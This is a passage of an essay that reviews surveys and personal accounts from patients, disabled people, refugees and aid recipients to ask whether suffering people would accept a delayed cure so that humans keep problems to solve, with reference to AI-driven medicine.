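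ALS patients campaigned for the drug Relyvrio, which the FDA approved in 2022. Its maker withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial failed. Patients can be wrong about a drug they campaign for, and a regulator who makes them wait may be helping them.

Peay and colleagues (2014) surveyed 119 parents and guardians of people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which weakens the muscles from early childhood and shortens life. The parents and guardians were willing to accept a serious risk in exchange for a treatment that slowed the weakness, even if it didn't cure the disease or lengthen life. People with Duchenne may see the risk differently from their parents. Still, the finding counts against the idea that families will tolerate a long wait for an eventual cure, because slowing the weakness matters most while the person still has strength to preserve.

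Cluster headache is a better test for acute suffering because it causes terrible pain but usually doesn't kill people. Burish and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,604 people with the condition, who rated its pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. Those who had been through labour rated labour pain 7.2. Sewell and colleagues (2006) interviewed 53 people who had treated their headaches with LSD or psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. Of the 26 who had taken psilocybin during an attack, 22 said it had stopped the attack.

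That number is weak evidence of how well psilocybin works, because people it had helped were more likely to come forward. But it does suggest how people with severe pain behave when they have no good treatment. They risked arrest, a bad trip and unknown substances in the mushrooms, because the alternative was to keep having the headaches while researchers looked for a treatment.

These people chose between relief now and more safety later, and they often chose relief. None of them answered a question about waiting so that humans would keep problems to solve. It would be surprising if they agreed to wait for the sake of a stranger's career, but it is possible, because people sometimes put more effort into a cause than into their own safety. Many ACT UP members did, though the cause they fought for was treatment.

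Patients who take risks attract more attention than those who don't. Most ALS patients didn't take lithium, and many people with HIV never used an underground buyers' club. They may have disliked the risks, lacked the money, or trusted their doctors. We would need to ask them before concluding that they were willing to wait.

### The computer scientist who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, who is at high risk of breast cancer, wrote in The Atlantic in June 2026 that she would wait longer for a cure. Her essay is titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She learned at 20 that she carries a mutation that raises her risk. Her mentor at the time, Dario Amodei, shared her hope of using AI to detect cancer. She is now 35, surgeons have recently removed her ovaries, and her mother had breast cancer at 45. Even so, she was hoping that OpenAI's next big model, GPT-6, would disappoint.

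Much of her argument is about medicine. Like some others, she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, and she thinks researchers aren't yet making full use of the AI they have. This reason is unrelated to leaving problems for humans, and it would no longer apply if the cure were ready.

Her other main reason is that institutions aren't prepared for such powerful systems. She gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared that someone would use it to make biological weapons, and restricted it so heavily that it became less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down.

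Her remark about "the things that make cancer worth curing", which Transformer quoted, may refer partly to human challenge, but she doesn't seem to want cancer itself to remain unsolved. She writes in The Atlantic that if curing cancer were the only result of building more powerful AI, she would cheer for its arrival. Someone who wanted to reserve the search for a cure for humans couldn't say that. She fears that the same technology will damage other parts of life.

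She also mentions a student who came to her "giddy with excitement" about a medical discovery made with AI's help. The example involves only one student, but it suggests that scientists can enjoy a discovery without doing all the work themselves. If so, the choice between relief and human challenge is less stark than defenders of delay assume.

Pierson is taking a serious risk by waiting, and she has already lost a great deal to surgery. But she has time, and the surgery gives her some protection. Someone whose cancer has spread may have neither, and might want the cure this year even if they shared all her fears about AI.

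Patient organisations have argued for decades over how quickly to approve drugs, but none of the large ones appears to have taken a prominent position on the calls to slow AI in 2026. That may be because many people, including Pierson, think AI's medical promises are exaggerated, or because the organisations are busy with existing treatments. Evidence of what ill people in general want from AI therefore has to come from other sources.

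### What 80,508 Claude users hoped for

The largest collection of answers comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), which reports on 80,508 interviews with people in 159 countries. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values.

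About 7,600 people (9.4%) mainly hoped that AI would help solve a big social problem such as disease, poverty or climate change. Health came up often in this group, and many of those who talked about it had a chronic illness, had lost relatives, or had seen a loved one misdiagnosed. A software engineer in Poland whose daughter has a neural disorder said that a cure mattered most to him. A freelancer in the United States said that Claude had helped them get a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones.

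Anthropic's related campaign, *There's hope in hard questions*, features Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for doctors to identify her chronic illness. She asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. Her story doesn't support the idea that long searches are good for people, though Anthropic sells AI and had an obvious reason to choose it.

The same interviews contain the best support for the view that humans should keep problems to solve. According to Anthropic, 16.3% of people feared that relying on AI would make them lose skills or think less, and 21.9% worried about losing control over their own lives and choices. Another 11.7% worried about meaning and creativity, including what humans would be for. Fewer said any of this had already happened to them. A student in South Korea had got excellent grades by memorising the AI's answers and felt ashamed.

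These fears can't be compared directly with the hopes for cures. The researchers recorded one main hope per person but every fear they mentioned, so the percentages for fears are bound to look larger. The same person could also have both. A father may want AI to cure his daughter and want her to do her own homework. He would contradict himself only if he wanted her to stay ill so that somebody still had a hard problem to work on.

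People who feared losing skills were mostly worried about their own thinking, which is different from wanting other people's diseases to remain unsolved. A student who stops using AI for essays gives up some convenience and gets the benefit herself. Accepting that trade is much easier than imposing one on a patient. People seemed to learn more from AI when they had chosen to learn. Of those in skilled trades, 45% said AI had already helped them learn, and only 4% had seen anyone's abilities decline because of it.

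Concern about meaning was higher in East Asia, at 13%, and tended to be lower in Africa, Latin America and much of South and Southeast Asia, where people worried more about jobs and whether AI was reliable. The interviews can't show that human challenge matters only to people whose other problems are solved, because a Claude user in Lagos may be much better off than her neighbours, and Anthropic didn't sort people by how much they were suffering.

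Everyone in the study already used Claude and had agreed to be interviewed by it, so the sample leaves out most people who dislike AI or can't afford it, and many who are too ill to use a chatbot. The company ran the study, asked about hopes before fears, and used Claude to sort the answers and pick out quotations, although people reviewed the quotations. A different sample, or an interviewer that didn't belong to the company, might have produced quite different proportions.

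Anthropic didn't ask interviewees whether they would accept a later cure so that humans could find it, so even a perfect sample wouldn't settle the matter. It could have asked the people who had just said they wanted a cure most, including the Polish engineer, who could have said whether his daughter should wait.

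## Do disabled people who refuse a cure support the case for waiting?

Some disabled people say they wouldn't take a cure even if it were free, safe and available today. A defender of delay could argue that if people can live well with an impairment (a bodily or mental limitation, such as paralysed legs) and would even choose to keep it, perhaps healthy people exaggerate the harm of leaving a disease uncured for another ten years.

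Much of the writing on this question starts from the social model of disability, which British activists developed in the 1970s. On this model, people with impairments are disabled mainly by barriers that society adds, such as buses with steps or employers who won't hire them. The respondents in the best-known survey of disabled people who refuse a cure were activists who had spent years campaigning for accessible buses.

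### The magic pill

Hahn and Belt (2004), in *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists*, surveyed members of ADAPT, an American group that first campaigned for accessible public transport and later for the help people need to live in their own homes instead of nursing homes. Its members practise civil disobedience and expect the police to arrest them. The police had tried to infiltrate the group so often that strangers couldn't do the interviews, so Hahn, a disabled man whom some members knew, ran the survey himself. He questioned demonstrators at protests in 1995 and 1998, and 156 of them completed enough of the questionnaire to be included in the results.

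The demonstrators rated, on a scale from one to seven, how much they agreed that they wouldn't want their disability cured "even if I could take a magic pill". 47% agreed, 45% disagreed and 8% chose the middle of the scale.

People who took pride in being disabled were much more likely to refuse the pill. Hahn and Belt measured this pride with statements such as "I feel proud to be a person with a disability", and people at the top of the index scored about 3.5 points higher on the pill question than people at the bottom. People who had become disabled before they were 18 also refused more often. How attached people felt to other disabled people, how much they relied on doctors, and how many protests they had joined made no clear difference.

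Part of this result is unsurprising, because one of the statements about pride was that the person was glad to be disabled, and someone who feels that way will rarely want a cure. The finding about age is more informative. Hahn and Belt found no sign that people disabled since childhood trusted doctors less, which suggests that this group hadn't stopped believing in cures after seeing many treatments fail. They did score higher on pride, probably because they had never known themselves without the disability.

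Most of the evidence suggests that the people who refused the pill did so because their disability was part of who they were, rather than because they loved struggle. If they had loved struggle, we would expect them to admire it in others, but they were less likely than the rest to think that disabled people are courageous for having overcome their disabilities (the correlation was −0.24, which is weak but unlikely to be chance). Hahn and Belt explain that many activists want to be treated as ordinary, not as an inspiration. Someone can enjoy a challenge and still hate being praised for it, so a few members may have valued the struggle.

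Hahn and Belt didn't record what disabilities people had or how severe they were, so we can't tell whether anyone in constant pain turned down the pill in their survey. ADAPT's members were also unusual, as Hahn and Belt acknowledge, and the pill was hypothetical.

In March 1990, dozens of protesters from the disability rights group ADAPT left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol because Congress was taking too long to pass the Americans with Disabilities Act. Many of them may not have wanted anyone to change their bodies, but they were unwilling to wait for the help they had asked for.

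### Which conditions do people want to keep?

*Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (2025), a review of research on genetic conditions, reports that people are more likely to welcome a cure if their condition causes pain, gets worse or shortens their lives, and less likely to want one if their impairment has stayed much the same since birth. The woman with the nerve disease belongs in the first group.

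Some people make this distinction within a single condition. Little People of America represents people of short stature, many of whom have achondroplasia, a genetic condition that affects bone growth. According to the review, the organisation opposes treatments that only make people grow faster. But it supports research into reducing spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine that can squeeze the nerves, and into reducing the need for corrective surgery.

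Spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, is a harder case because it can be very serious. When the drug nusinersen arrived, some adults with the condition felt that taking it would conflict with their pride in being disabled. Some also thought the money would do more good if spent on services that let people live independently. *Impairment Experiences, Identity and Attitudes Towards Genetic Screening* reports that people with types III and IV, which begin later, were more likely to call their health poor than people with type II, which is usually more severe. This may be because people who remember being stronger feel the loss, while those who were never strong have no earlier strength to compare with.

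Autistic people often reject the idea of a cure. In *Whose Expertise Is It?* (2017), autistic adults rated finding a cure as much less important than non-autistic people did. Many who explained their answers said that autism isn't a disease, and one thought it harmful to spend so much on a cure instead of on support. But in about 15% of the explanations, people expressed some sympathy for the view of autism as a medical condition, and one of these people said they struggled with being autistic.

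The pride that predicted refusal in ADAPT may also be uncommon among disabled people as a whole. In a survey at Stanford Medicine, only 28.4% of respondents who reported a disability, as American law defines it, thought of themselves as disabled, according to *Disability Identity Among Diverse Learners and Employees at an Academic Medical Center*. Staff and students at a medical school aren't typical either, and some may avoid the word because they fear discrimination. Still, people who don't think of their condition as part of their identity lack the main reason ADAPT's members seem to have had for refusing a cure.

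Families may want a cure more than the person they care for does. In a 2026 survey, *Knowledge, attitudes, and perspectives on gene therapy for Fragile X syndrome*, 94% of 342 caregivers said they would consider exploring gene therapy for fragile X, an inherited condition that often causes intellectual disability. People with fragile X might answer differently, and exploring a treatment is a much smaller commitment than having it.

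### What do people mean when they say no?

Eli Clare, a writer with cerebral palsy, says that strangers have asked him in public whether he would take a cure, expecting him to say yes. URevolution's *disabled people dont need to be fixed* quotes his reason for saying no: "I have no idea who I would be without this particular body". His book *Brilliant Imperfection* (2017) is probably the fullest case against treating cure as the main goal for disabled people.

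Clare's answer makes good sense for a lifelong condition that has shaped how he speaks, moves and writes. It is harder to apply to the woman whose nerve disease began at 38. She may know exactly who she would be without it, because she was that person two years ago.

*Disabled People Explained*, an essay from Disability Thinking, says that some disabled people mean it literally when they reject a cure. Most mean, more loosely, that they are so used to their disabilities that they can't picture life without them, though many would be happy to have less pain or more stamina. The writer, who is four feet tall and has a deeply curved spine, would love to breathe more easily but finds it strange to wish for a whole new body. The essay adds that most disabled people have more urgent things to think about, such as whether earning an extra $20 will cost them hundreds of dollars in benefits.

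In *Why I Don’t Want to be Cured*, Medhurst (2007) is asked to imagine a magic wand and says he might be tempted, "maybe for a day". In *If a cure existed for your disability, would you take it?*, Lucy Catchpole (2021) says she thinks people should stop asking. She calls the choice a fantasy, since few disabilities are curable, and compares the question to asking a short person whether they would choose to be tall. After becoming disabled as a teenager, she looked for other disabled people on television and the early internet, and kept meeting the idea that a proud disabled person would turn down a cure. She felt she wouldn't be welcome unless she could say the same. She also says that much of what makes disability hard for her comes from her own body and not from barriers.

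Catchpole's is a fair objection to this whole discussion, which assumes a cure that doesn't exist. But if an AI system could supply the cure, the choice would become real, and somebody would have to decide whether to offer it.

Critics of cure also complain that pursuing one can delay help disabled people need now. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, held a public conversation about cure with three disabled writers and teachers. Its event description, *Questioning Cure*, warns that people who aim at a cure sometimes try to fix disabled people instead of helping them flourish, and sometimes mistake a difference for a disease. Money can then go to a cure that may come in thirty years while a disabled person can't get a wheelchair this year. Hahn and Belt mention disabled people who complain that doctors neglect their present illnesses to pursue a cure for their impairments.

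These critics are often protesting against delayed relief, so it would be odd to quote them in support of a policy that makes people wait even longer.

### When the body itself hurts

Other disabled writers have argued that their own movement was too slow to admit that some impairments cause pain whatever society does. Liz Crow, a British activist and artist, wrote in 1996 that the social model had transformed her life. She also thought activists had become afraid that talking about impairment would support the view of disability as a tragedy. Removing a step helps a wheelchair user, but it doesn't remove pain or exhaustion, and Crow wanted the movement to be able to say so.

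In 2001, the philosopher Susan Wendell, who has a chronic illness that causes severe fatigue and pain, distinguished between healthy and unhealthy disabled people. A healthy disabled person has a fairly stable impairment, such as blindness, and doesn't feel ill. An unhealthy one may be in pain, unable to predict how she will feel tomorrow, or getting worse. Wendell argued that justice can't remove all of this suffering, and that some unhealthy disabled people want a cure for their bodies as well as an end to prejudice.

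Someone can be glad of how an illness has changed her and still want it to end. In *The Rejected Body* (1996), Wendell wrote that she couldn't wish she had never become ill, because illness had made her a person she was glad to be. But she also said she would gladly accept a cure.

Alyson Patsavas, a disability scholar who lives with chronic pain, objects to the common picture of pain as a private tragedy that makes life unliveable. She argues that other people affect how bad the pain is, for instance by believing or doubting the person who has it. She is right that a life with severe pain can be worth living, but this gives little support to delaying relief, because such a life can still include ten years of avoidable pain.

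The closest match to the woman with the nerve disease is Courtney Bailey, who has occipital neuralgia, a rare nerve disorder. In *On the Impossible* (Bailey, 2019), she says that almost every day it feels like someone is repeatedly stabbing her in the back of the head. She has tried neurologists, pain clinics, chiropractic, an implanted nerve stimulator and several operations to disable the nerves, but the relief never lasts. After one operation, a nurse told her to settle down because her cries were disturbing the other patients.

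Bailey supports much of the criticism of medicine but thinks that writers who oppose cure have invented an ideal disabled person, who accepts her impairment as natural and isn't tempted by what doctors offer. By that standard, someone desperate for relief looks weak-willed or fooled by doctors. Bailey finds this ideal in *Brilliant Imperfection*, where she thinks Clare ranks acceptance above treatment and treatment above cure. She also credits him with including people who disagree, one of whom told him that the "chronic fatiguing hell pain" she lived with was not a healthy variation.

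People could easily build a similar ideal around keeping problems for humans to solve. The good patient would bear her pain bravely while scientists worked, and one who begged for the cure would seem to lack character. Bailey's essay is a useful warning against this because she refuses to call her pain a source of wisdom. She is proud of having survived it but doesn't claim to have overcome it.

She already has to wait for relief that exists. Opioids are the only medicine that has consistently helped her. Rules meant to prevent abuse require her to wait 30 days for each refill, so she has always run out by the day she collects it. When one pharmacist refused to serve her, another could supply only part of the prescription, so she rationed her pills and spent the month in more pain than usual.

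Those rules at least have a safety reason, since opioids kill people, but she still resents how she is treated under them. She also says she couldn't have written the essay without the relief that medical treatment gave her. Anyone who values human challenge should count that hard intellectual work, along with everything else people in severe pain would attempt if they weren't in pain.

### Can people be content while they wait?

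Defenders of delay can also point to evidence that disabled people are often happier than outsiders expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Doctors seem especially likely to assume otherwise. In a 2021 survey cited in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, 82.4% of 714 American physicians said that people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people.

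These numbers are consistent with a lot of suffering, since nearly half of the people in Albrecht and Devlieger's group didn't call their quality of life good. Surveys may also miss those who are worst off. Bahsoun, Kuiper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating patient perspectives on participating in scientific research and clinical trials*, found that 58% of people with spinal cord injuries were satisfied with their lives as a whole, but only 159 of the 1,000 patients they approached took part.

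The sociologist Tom Shakespeare explains some of disabled people's contentment in a passage in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014). People adapt by finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to the shops instead of walking. They cope by changing what they expect, so that half a mile becomes a satisfying outing. They also learn to value other things. All of this takes effort and ingenuity, and some are rightly proud of it. But it works better for some problems than for others. Someone who can't walk to the shops may be able to wheel there, but someone with nerve pain all day may have no similar way around it.

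It also matters whether people are waiting for a cure. *Happily Hopeless* (2009), by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, began with 30 patients who had just received a permanent colostomy or similar opening and 41 whose surgeons might be able to reverse theirs. Anatomy mostly decides which kind a patient gets, so the two groups had much the same disability and differed mainly in what they could hope for. Patients received questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

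Patients with reversible openings were slightly happier at first, as most people would expect, but six months later those with permanent openings were happier. On a scale of life satisfaction from 1 to 7, the average rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group. Patients also rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. That average rose from 5.57 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 in the reversible group. The reversible group's decline could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups changed probably wasn't.

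Smith and colleagues suggest that hope made it harder for people to adjust. Someone who expects to recover may put off the painful task of accepting her loss, since she may never have to. She may also keep comparing her life with the better one she expects.

Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end of the study. By the last questionnaire, surgeons had reversed the openings of 13 patients, and the researchers left out those patients' later scores. So the reversible group increasingly consisted of people who were still waiting, some of whom may have been unhappy because their operations had been postponed. That would undermine the theory about hope, but it would hardly strengthen the case for waiting.

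*After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) seems to have used many of the same colostomy patients, but with a broader measure of well-being that included how calm or depressed they felt. It found no significant difference between patients with permanent and reversible colostomies, although it mainly compared people's predictions with what happened. The effect of hope may therefore be real but limited to how people judge their lives overall.

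Even if the disability paradox is real, it is weak evidence about challenge-based delay. Most people in those studies had no cure to wait for and had got on with their lives. The woman with the nerve disease would know that a cure was coming in ten years and that a machine could provide it this week. She would be more like the patients with reversible openings, but they were waiting for their bodies to heal and for a surgeon, and nobody was withholding the operation so that others could work on it. The study didn't measure how patients feel when they know that someone has chosen to make them wait, but it would be surprising if knowing this made them feel better.

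A government could try to get around this by hiding the cure, so that she would think her disease was permanent and learn to live with it. She might even become happier, but she couldn't agree to a wait she didn't know about. And nobody concludes from the colostomy study that surgeons should stop reversing colostomies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism*, Loewenstein says that you would never recommend a permanent colostomy when a temporary one will work.

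Peeters and colleagues' main finding is another reason to distrust an early agreement to wait. They asked 54 people who had recently lost a limb to predict how they would feel three months later. Among those with complete answers, well-being was 56.2 at the start and 56.1 three months later, although they had expected it to reach 63.4. The colostomy patients were too hopeful as well. The comparisons between patients and the public suggested that healthy people tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how well they would adapt to illness. A woman in the first weeks of her disease might agree to wait because she is sure she'll get used to it, and find after a year that she hasn't.

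### Is contentment only a matter of getting used to it?

Some people dismiss disabled people's happiness as mere adaptation, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If that were right, the disability paradox wouldn't support the case for delay, because the contentment would only show how far people had lowered their expectations.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks this dismissal is unfair. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability is a difference that doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She replies that everybody's preferences adapt to their circumstances, so adaptation alone can't discredit what a disabled person says about her own life. To set that person's testimony aside, we would need a separate reason to believe that disability is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. Otherwise a bigot could use the same argument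 to dismiss gay people who say they are happy to be gay.

This reply seems right, but it applies to everyone's testimony. If we should believe the ADAPT member who is glad of her disability, we should also believe Bailey when she says her pain is terrible. A defender of delay can't accept the ADAPT member's testimony and dismiss Bailey's as impatience or prejudice against disabled bodies. Barnes also allows that a disability can be bad in some respects, such as being painful, even if it doesn't make the person's life worse overall.

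She also does not think her view makes it acceptable to disable people. Blinding a sighted person would be wrong even if blind people's lives go just as well, because it interferes with their life without their consent and forces a difficult change on them. This reasoning helps explain why nobody should force a cure on Clare, for whom losing his tremor would be a difficult change. It also counts against stopping patients from taking a cure they want, since that interferes with their lives too, though less violently than injuring them would.

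### Refusing relief and being refused it

If every ADAPT member in the survey were offered the magic pill, then judging by their stated views, roughly 73 of the 156 would refuse it and 70 would want to take it. Withholding the pill wouldn't help the first group, who could refuse it anyway, and would deny the second group a cure. The survey is therefore poor support for making anyone wait, since almost half of these committed activists wanted to be cured.

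People who would refuse the pill also have no particular reason to want human scientists to keep looking for it. Clare objects to the search itself, because he thinks it treats people like him as defective. He would presumably find it insulting to prolong the search for the scientists' sake, and he might well object to their treating his body as an interesting problem.

The best argument for keeping a cure even from people who want it comes from Deaf culture. Many Deaf people see themselves as a minority with its own language. If most parents choose cochlear implants for their deaf children, fewer children may learn to sign, and people who refused implants will have fewer people to talk to. So one person's cure can harm someone who refused it. That is a serious loss, and some critics have even called the implants a form of genocide.

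The Deaf argument against a cure doesn't apply well to acute suffering. People with chronic pain form support groups and help each other a great deal, but they don't need more people to be in pain to keep a language alive. Even in the Deaf case, the argument is about protecting a community, so it would apply just as much to an implant invented entirely by humans.

Someone can also refuse a cure without wanting to withhold it from others. One person in *Whose Expertise Is It?* didn't think autism needed curing, but said of a possible cure that "I wouldn't deny it to others", especially people more severely affected by autism. That is only one comment, and ADAPT's members might have disagreed about it. But it seems a more natural attitude for someone who refuses the pill than wanting everybody else to go without.

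A person who turns down a cure can also change her mind later. An ADAPT member might refuse the pill at 42 because she likes her life as it is. At 60, after decades of pushing a wheelchair, her shoulders may hurt so much that she can't sleep, and she could take the pill then. The woman with the nerve disease doesn't have that choice until year ten.

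## Do people in poverty, exile or war want to solve their own problems first?

In late 2017, about 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from western Myanmar, fled ethnic cleansing to Bangladesh. They live on rations in the largest refugee camp in the world, and Bangladesh doesn't let them take formal jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley et al., 2022) reports that refugees there regularly asked for work, often just to keep their hands busy. If people with so little would give up some relief to be useful, people who think humans should keep problems to solve would have support from those who are suffering.

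### Refugees who worked for nothing

Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 of these refugees into three groups for an eight-week experiment. The first group worked about three days a week for 150 taka ($1.77) a day. Four times each working day, they walked around their part of the camp and ticked off on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The four rounds took about two and a half hours in all. The second group was paid the same 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group was paid 50 taka for answering it.

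The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures into one index. Compared with the control group, the workers improved by 0.21 units. The cash group improved by 0.06 units, but that difference could be due to chance. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Losing a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar had apparently increased depression, and the job reduced it by almost as much.

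At the end, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked what wage they would need. About 70% would work for nothing, though Hussam and colleagues give 66% in the published abstract. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka to answer a short survey instead. Most declined, so about 55% of all the workers chose to keep counting their neighbours unpaid, giving up roughly as much money as the average refugee in the study had saved.

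These were real choices by very poor people, most of whom had symptoms of depression, and they are better evidence about the value of work than any argument from a philosopher living in comfort. People in acute suffering can want a role badly enough to give up money for it.

It is less clear that the workers wanted a challenge. They made many mistakes at first, but from the third week only about 5% of them made any, so the job can't have stayed difficult for long. Its usefulness to the community didn't seem to explain much of the benefit either. The clearest change was in how people ranked themselves within their families. Men who worked ranked themselves higher than before, while men who only received cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both groups. Perhaps the men mostly wanted to provide for their families again, rather than to have a hard problem to solve.

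The researchers also created these jobs without stopping the rice deliveries or taking any other relief away. They thought of a task, explained why aid organisations would find the results useful, and paid refugees to do it. The refugees had been idle mainly because the law kept them out of work, so changing the law would give many more of them a role.

The workers who turned down the 200 taka chose to give up their own money for one week to keep their own role. Challenge-based delay would be more like asking them to spend ten more years in the camp so that aid workers could keep a meaningful job. PIDE's *The Psychosocial Value Of Employment*, a summary of a talk by Hussam, says that when people in the camp are asked how to help, they answer "help us go back home and give us work."

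The experiment also has limits as evidence about work. It lasted two months, and women took part only if their husbands allowed it. Some people may have worked for free in the hope of a later job, although giving half the participants a certificate to show employers made no difference to their wellbeing.

### The same cash with a different message

How a giver describes the help may also affect how much people feel in charge of their lives. Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, tested this in Nairobi, where 565 residents of informal settlements received a cash gift worth about two days' wages. Everyone got the same amount, but the researchers varied the name and purpose of the organisation supposedly giving it.

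FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024) reports that some people heard the money came from a Poverty Alleviation Organization, which wanted to "reduce financial hardship among the poor". Others heard that it came from an organisation that helped individuals pursue their goals, or from one that helped people support their community. Both the goals message and the community message made people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful about moving up in life, but only the community message made them significantly more likely to choose to learn new skills.

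In this study, giving people agency required changing only a sentence, without reducing the help or delaying the money. But two days' wages won't change anyone's life, and a government could abuse the same technique by describing a ten-year wait for a cure as an empowerment programme.

In a second study, Thomas and colleagues asked recipients to predict which message would best encourage people in their community to build skills. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments, these predictions ranked the messages more accurately than the researchers' pilot tests did. This suggests that poor people can be better judges of what will motivate their neighbours than the people designing the help. That is a good reason to ask them before deciding that hardship will motivate people.

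Another trial in Kenya gives a reason for caution about how much people's preferences matter. In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, researchers asked people how much cash they would accept in place of a farming or poultry programme, then randomly assigned them cash or a programme. Those who got the one they valued more ended up no better off and felt no more autonomous than the others. But nobody in the trial controlled which one they got. Refugees in Uganda who could decide how to spend their money often valued that freedom, according to IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community*.

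### "Too much assistance too fast"

Some aid recipients ask for help to come more slowly. *Time to Listen* (Anderson, Brown and Jean, 2012) draws on conversations with almost 6,000 people in 20 places that had received international aid. Between 2005 and 2009, teams from more than 125 organisations asked them about the combined effect of all the aid projects they had seen. People nearly always began by saying that aid was good and that they were grateful, then criticised it.

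Very few people wanted more aid, but almost everyone wanted "smarter" aid. Many said aid arrived too quickly or made people dependent. A policeman in Thailand complained of "too much assistance too fast" and thought people should ask for help only when they couldn't help themselves. A villager in Sri Lanka wanted the money for food aid to be spent on infrastructure instead, because three-quarters of the village's families got rations every month but remained poor.

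These comments are the closest anyone quoted in the book comes to asking for delayed relief, and a defender of delay should take them seriously. But both speakers thought the aid was bad for the people receiving it, and neither wanted to preserve an interesting problem for someone else. The policeman's rule also allows help for people who can't help themselves, which would include a woman with an incurable nerve disease. He was talking about other people, since he warned the agencies that they were turning "them" into beggars.

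People spoke differently about help when their survival was at stake. Someone in Kosovo said "It saved our lives" and didn't know whom to thank first. In Angola, many people wanted seeds, tools and training instead of more gifts, and one said that "the help we are getting is for today only." They wanted help that would let them do more for themselves later, but someone who asks for seeds in order to farm would not want to wait ten years for them.

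Recipients were also suspicious of helpers who seemed to need them to stay poor. A woman in Kenya felt that donors preferred short-term programmes because these kept the community dependent and the donors in work. Some people in other countries said something similar. Their suspicion is probably unfair to most aid workers, but it resembles Harrington's complaint that Roche used patients' desperation.

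The conversations are weak evidence about the worst-off. The teams talked to government ministers and business owners as well as poor villagers. The listeners mostly worked for aid organisations, which might have made people more polite or more hopeful of getting something. A reviewer on Oxfam's development blog found the criticisms of aid highly convincing but complained about "the crassness of its generalizations". Still, Anderson and colleagues report that most people wanted aid to continue, which seems unlikely if they preferred to struggle alone.

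### A child's life or more income

Researchers can also ask poor people to weigh one kind of relief against another. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to decide how much saving a life is worth compared with raising a poor family's income. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) says that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make such choices, so GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask them.

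IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports on more than 1,800 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked them what they would pay to reduce their own and their children's risk of death. Interviewers also asked them to imagine deciding for their community between a programme that saved lives and one that gave out cash. IDinsight estimated from the answers that people valued preventing the death of someone aged five or over at $40,721, and the death of a younger child at $65,906. The first figure was 1.7 times GiveWell's median staff estimate at the time, and the second was 4.9 times.

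GiveWell's staff had thought hard about these numbers and had every reason to get them right, but they valued saving a young child much less than the people they were trying to help did. Someone deciding how long poor families should wait for relief could easily make a similar mistake.

In 2025, IDinsight repeated part of the survey (*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*). About a quarter of the people it asked in Kenya said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of extra cash gifts. Many also preferred a programme that reduced anaemia in children to any amount of cash, even though anaemia is usually much less serious than death.

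Neither survey mentioned keeping problems for humans to solve. But if someone won't trade a child's life for money, however many of her neighbours it would feed, we would expect her to refuse to trade it for more interesting problems. This inference isn't certain, because IDinsight thinks some people may have been rejecting the idea of putting a price on life. They might also refuse to answer a question about keeping problems to solve, but that wouldn't mean they agreed to wait for relief.

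Many people valued human achievement, and one reason they gave for wanting the child to live was that she might go on to achieve a great deal, for herself and for others. This matters for the defense of human challenge because the child may become a researcher herself, which a defender who thinks only about the current researchers overlooks.

### Did anyone ask them about the aid cuts?

In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cut most of its foreign aid. Supporters of the cuts cited waste and the cost to American taxpayers, among other reasons, but some also said poor countries should stop depending on aid. Some African politicians made a similar argument. Uhuru Kenyatta, a former president of Kenya, told a health conference that people shouldn't cry about the lost money and should work out how to support themselves.

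This is about as close as real politics has come to withholding help for the good of people's characters. But there are other reasons to cut aid, which costs money and doesn't always work. Many people who wanted the cuts would presumably not object to a free programme that succeeded. The self-reliance argument is also about the recipients' own effort, while the patient in the example would be waiting for somebody else's.

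*What do people in middle-income countries think about cuts* (Clancy and Prozorovsky, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 20,888 adults in 16 countries, each of which had lost more than 75% of its American aid. In Ghana, 50% expected the end of most US humanitarian aid to have a mostly negative impact on their country and 24% expected a mostly positive one. The figures were 32% and 17% in Kenya, 35% and 30% in Nigeria, and 22% for both in Peru. In several countries, about half of respondents weren't sure.

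Some of those who expected a positive impact may have been thinking of self-reliance. Others may dislike the United States or believe that officials stole the aid. Pew asked about the impact on the country, so we can't tell which reasons people had. It also surveyed the general public in middle-income countries, where many people have never needed food aid or a free clinic, rather than the refugees and hungry families who had the most to lose.

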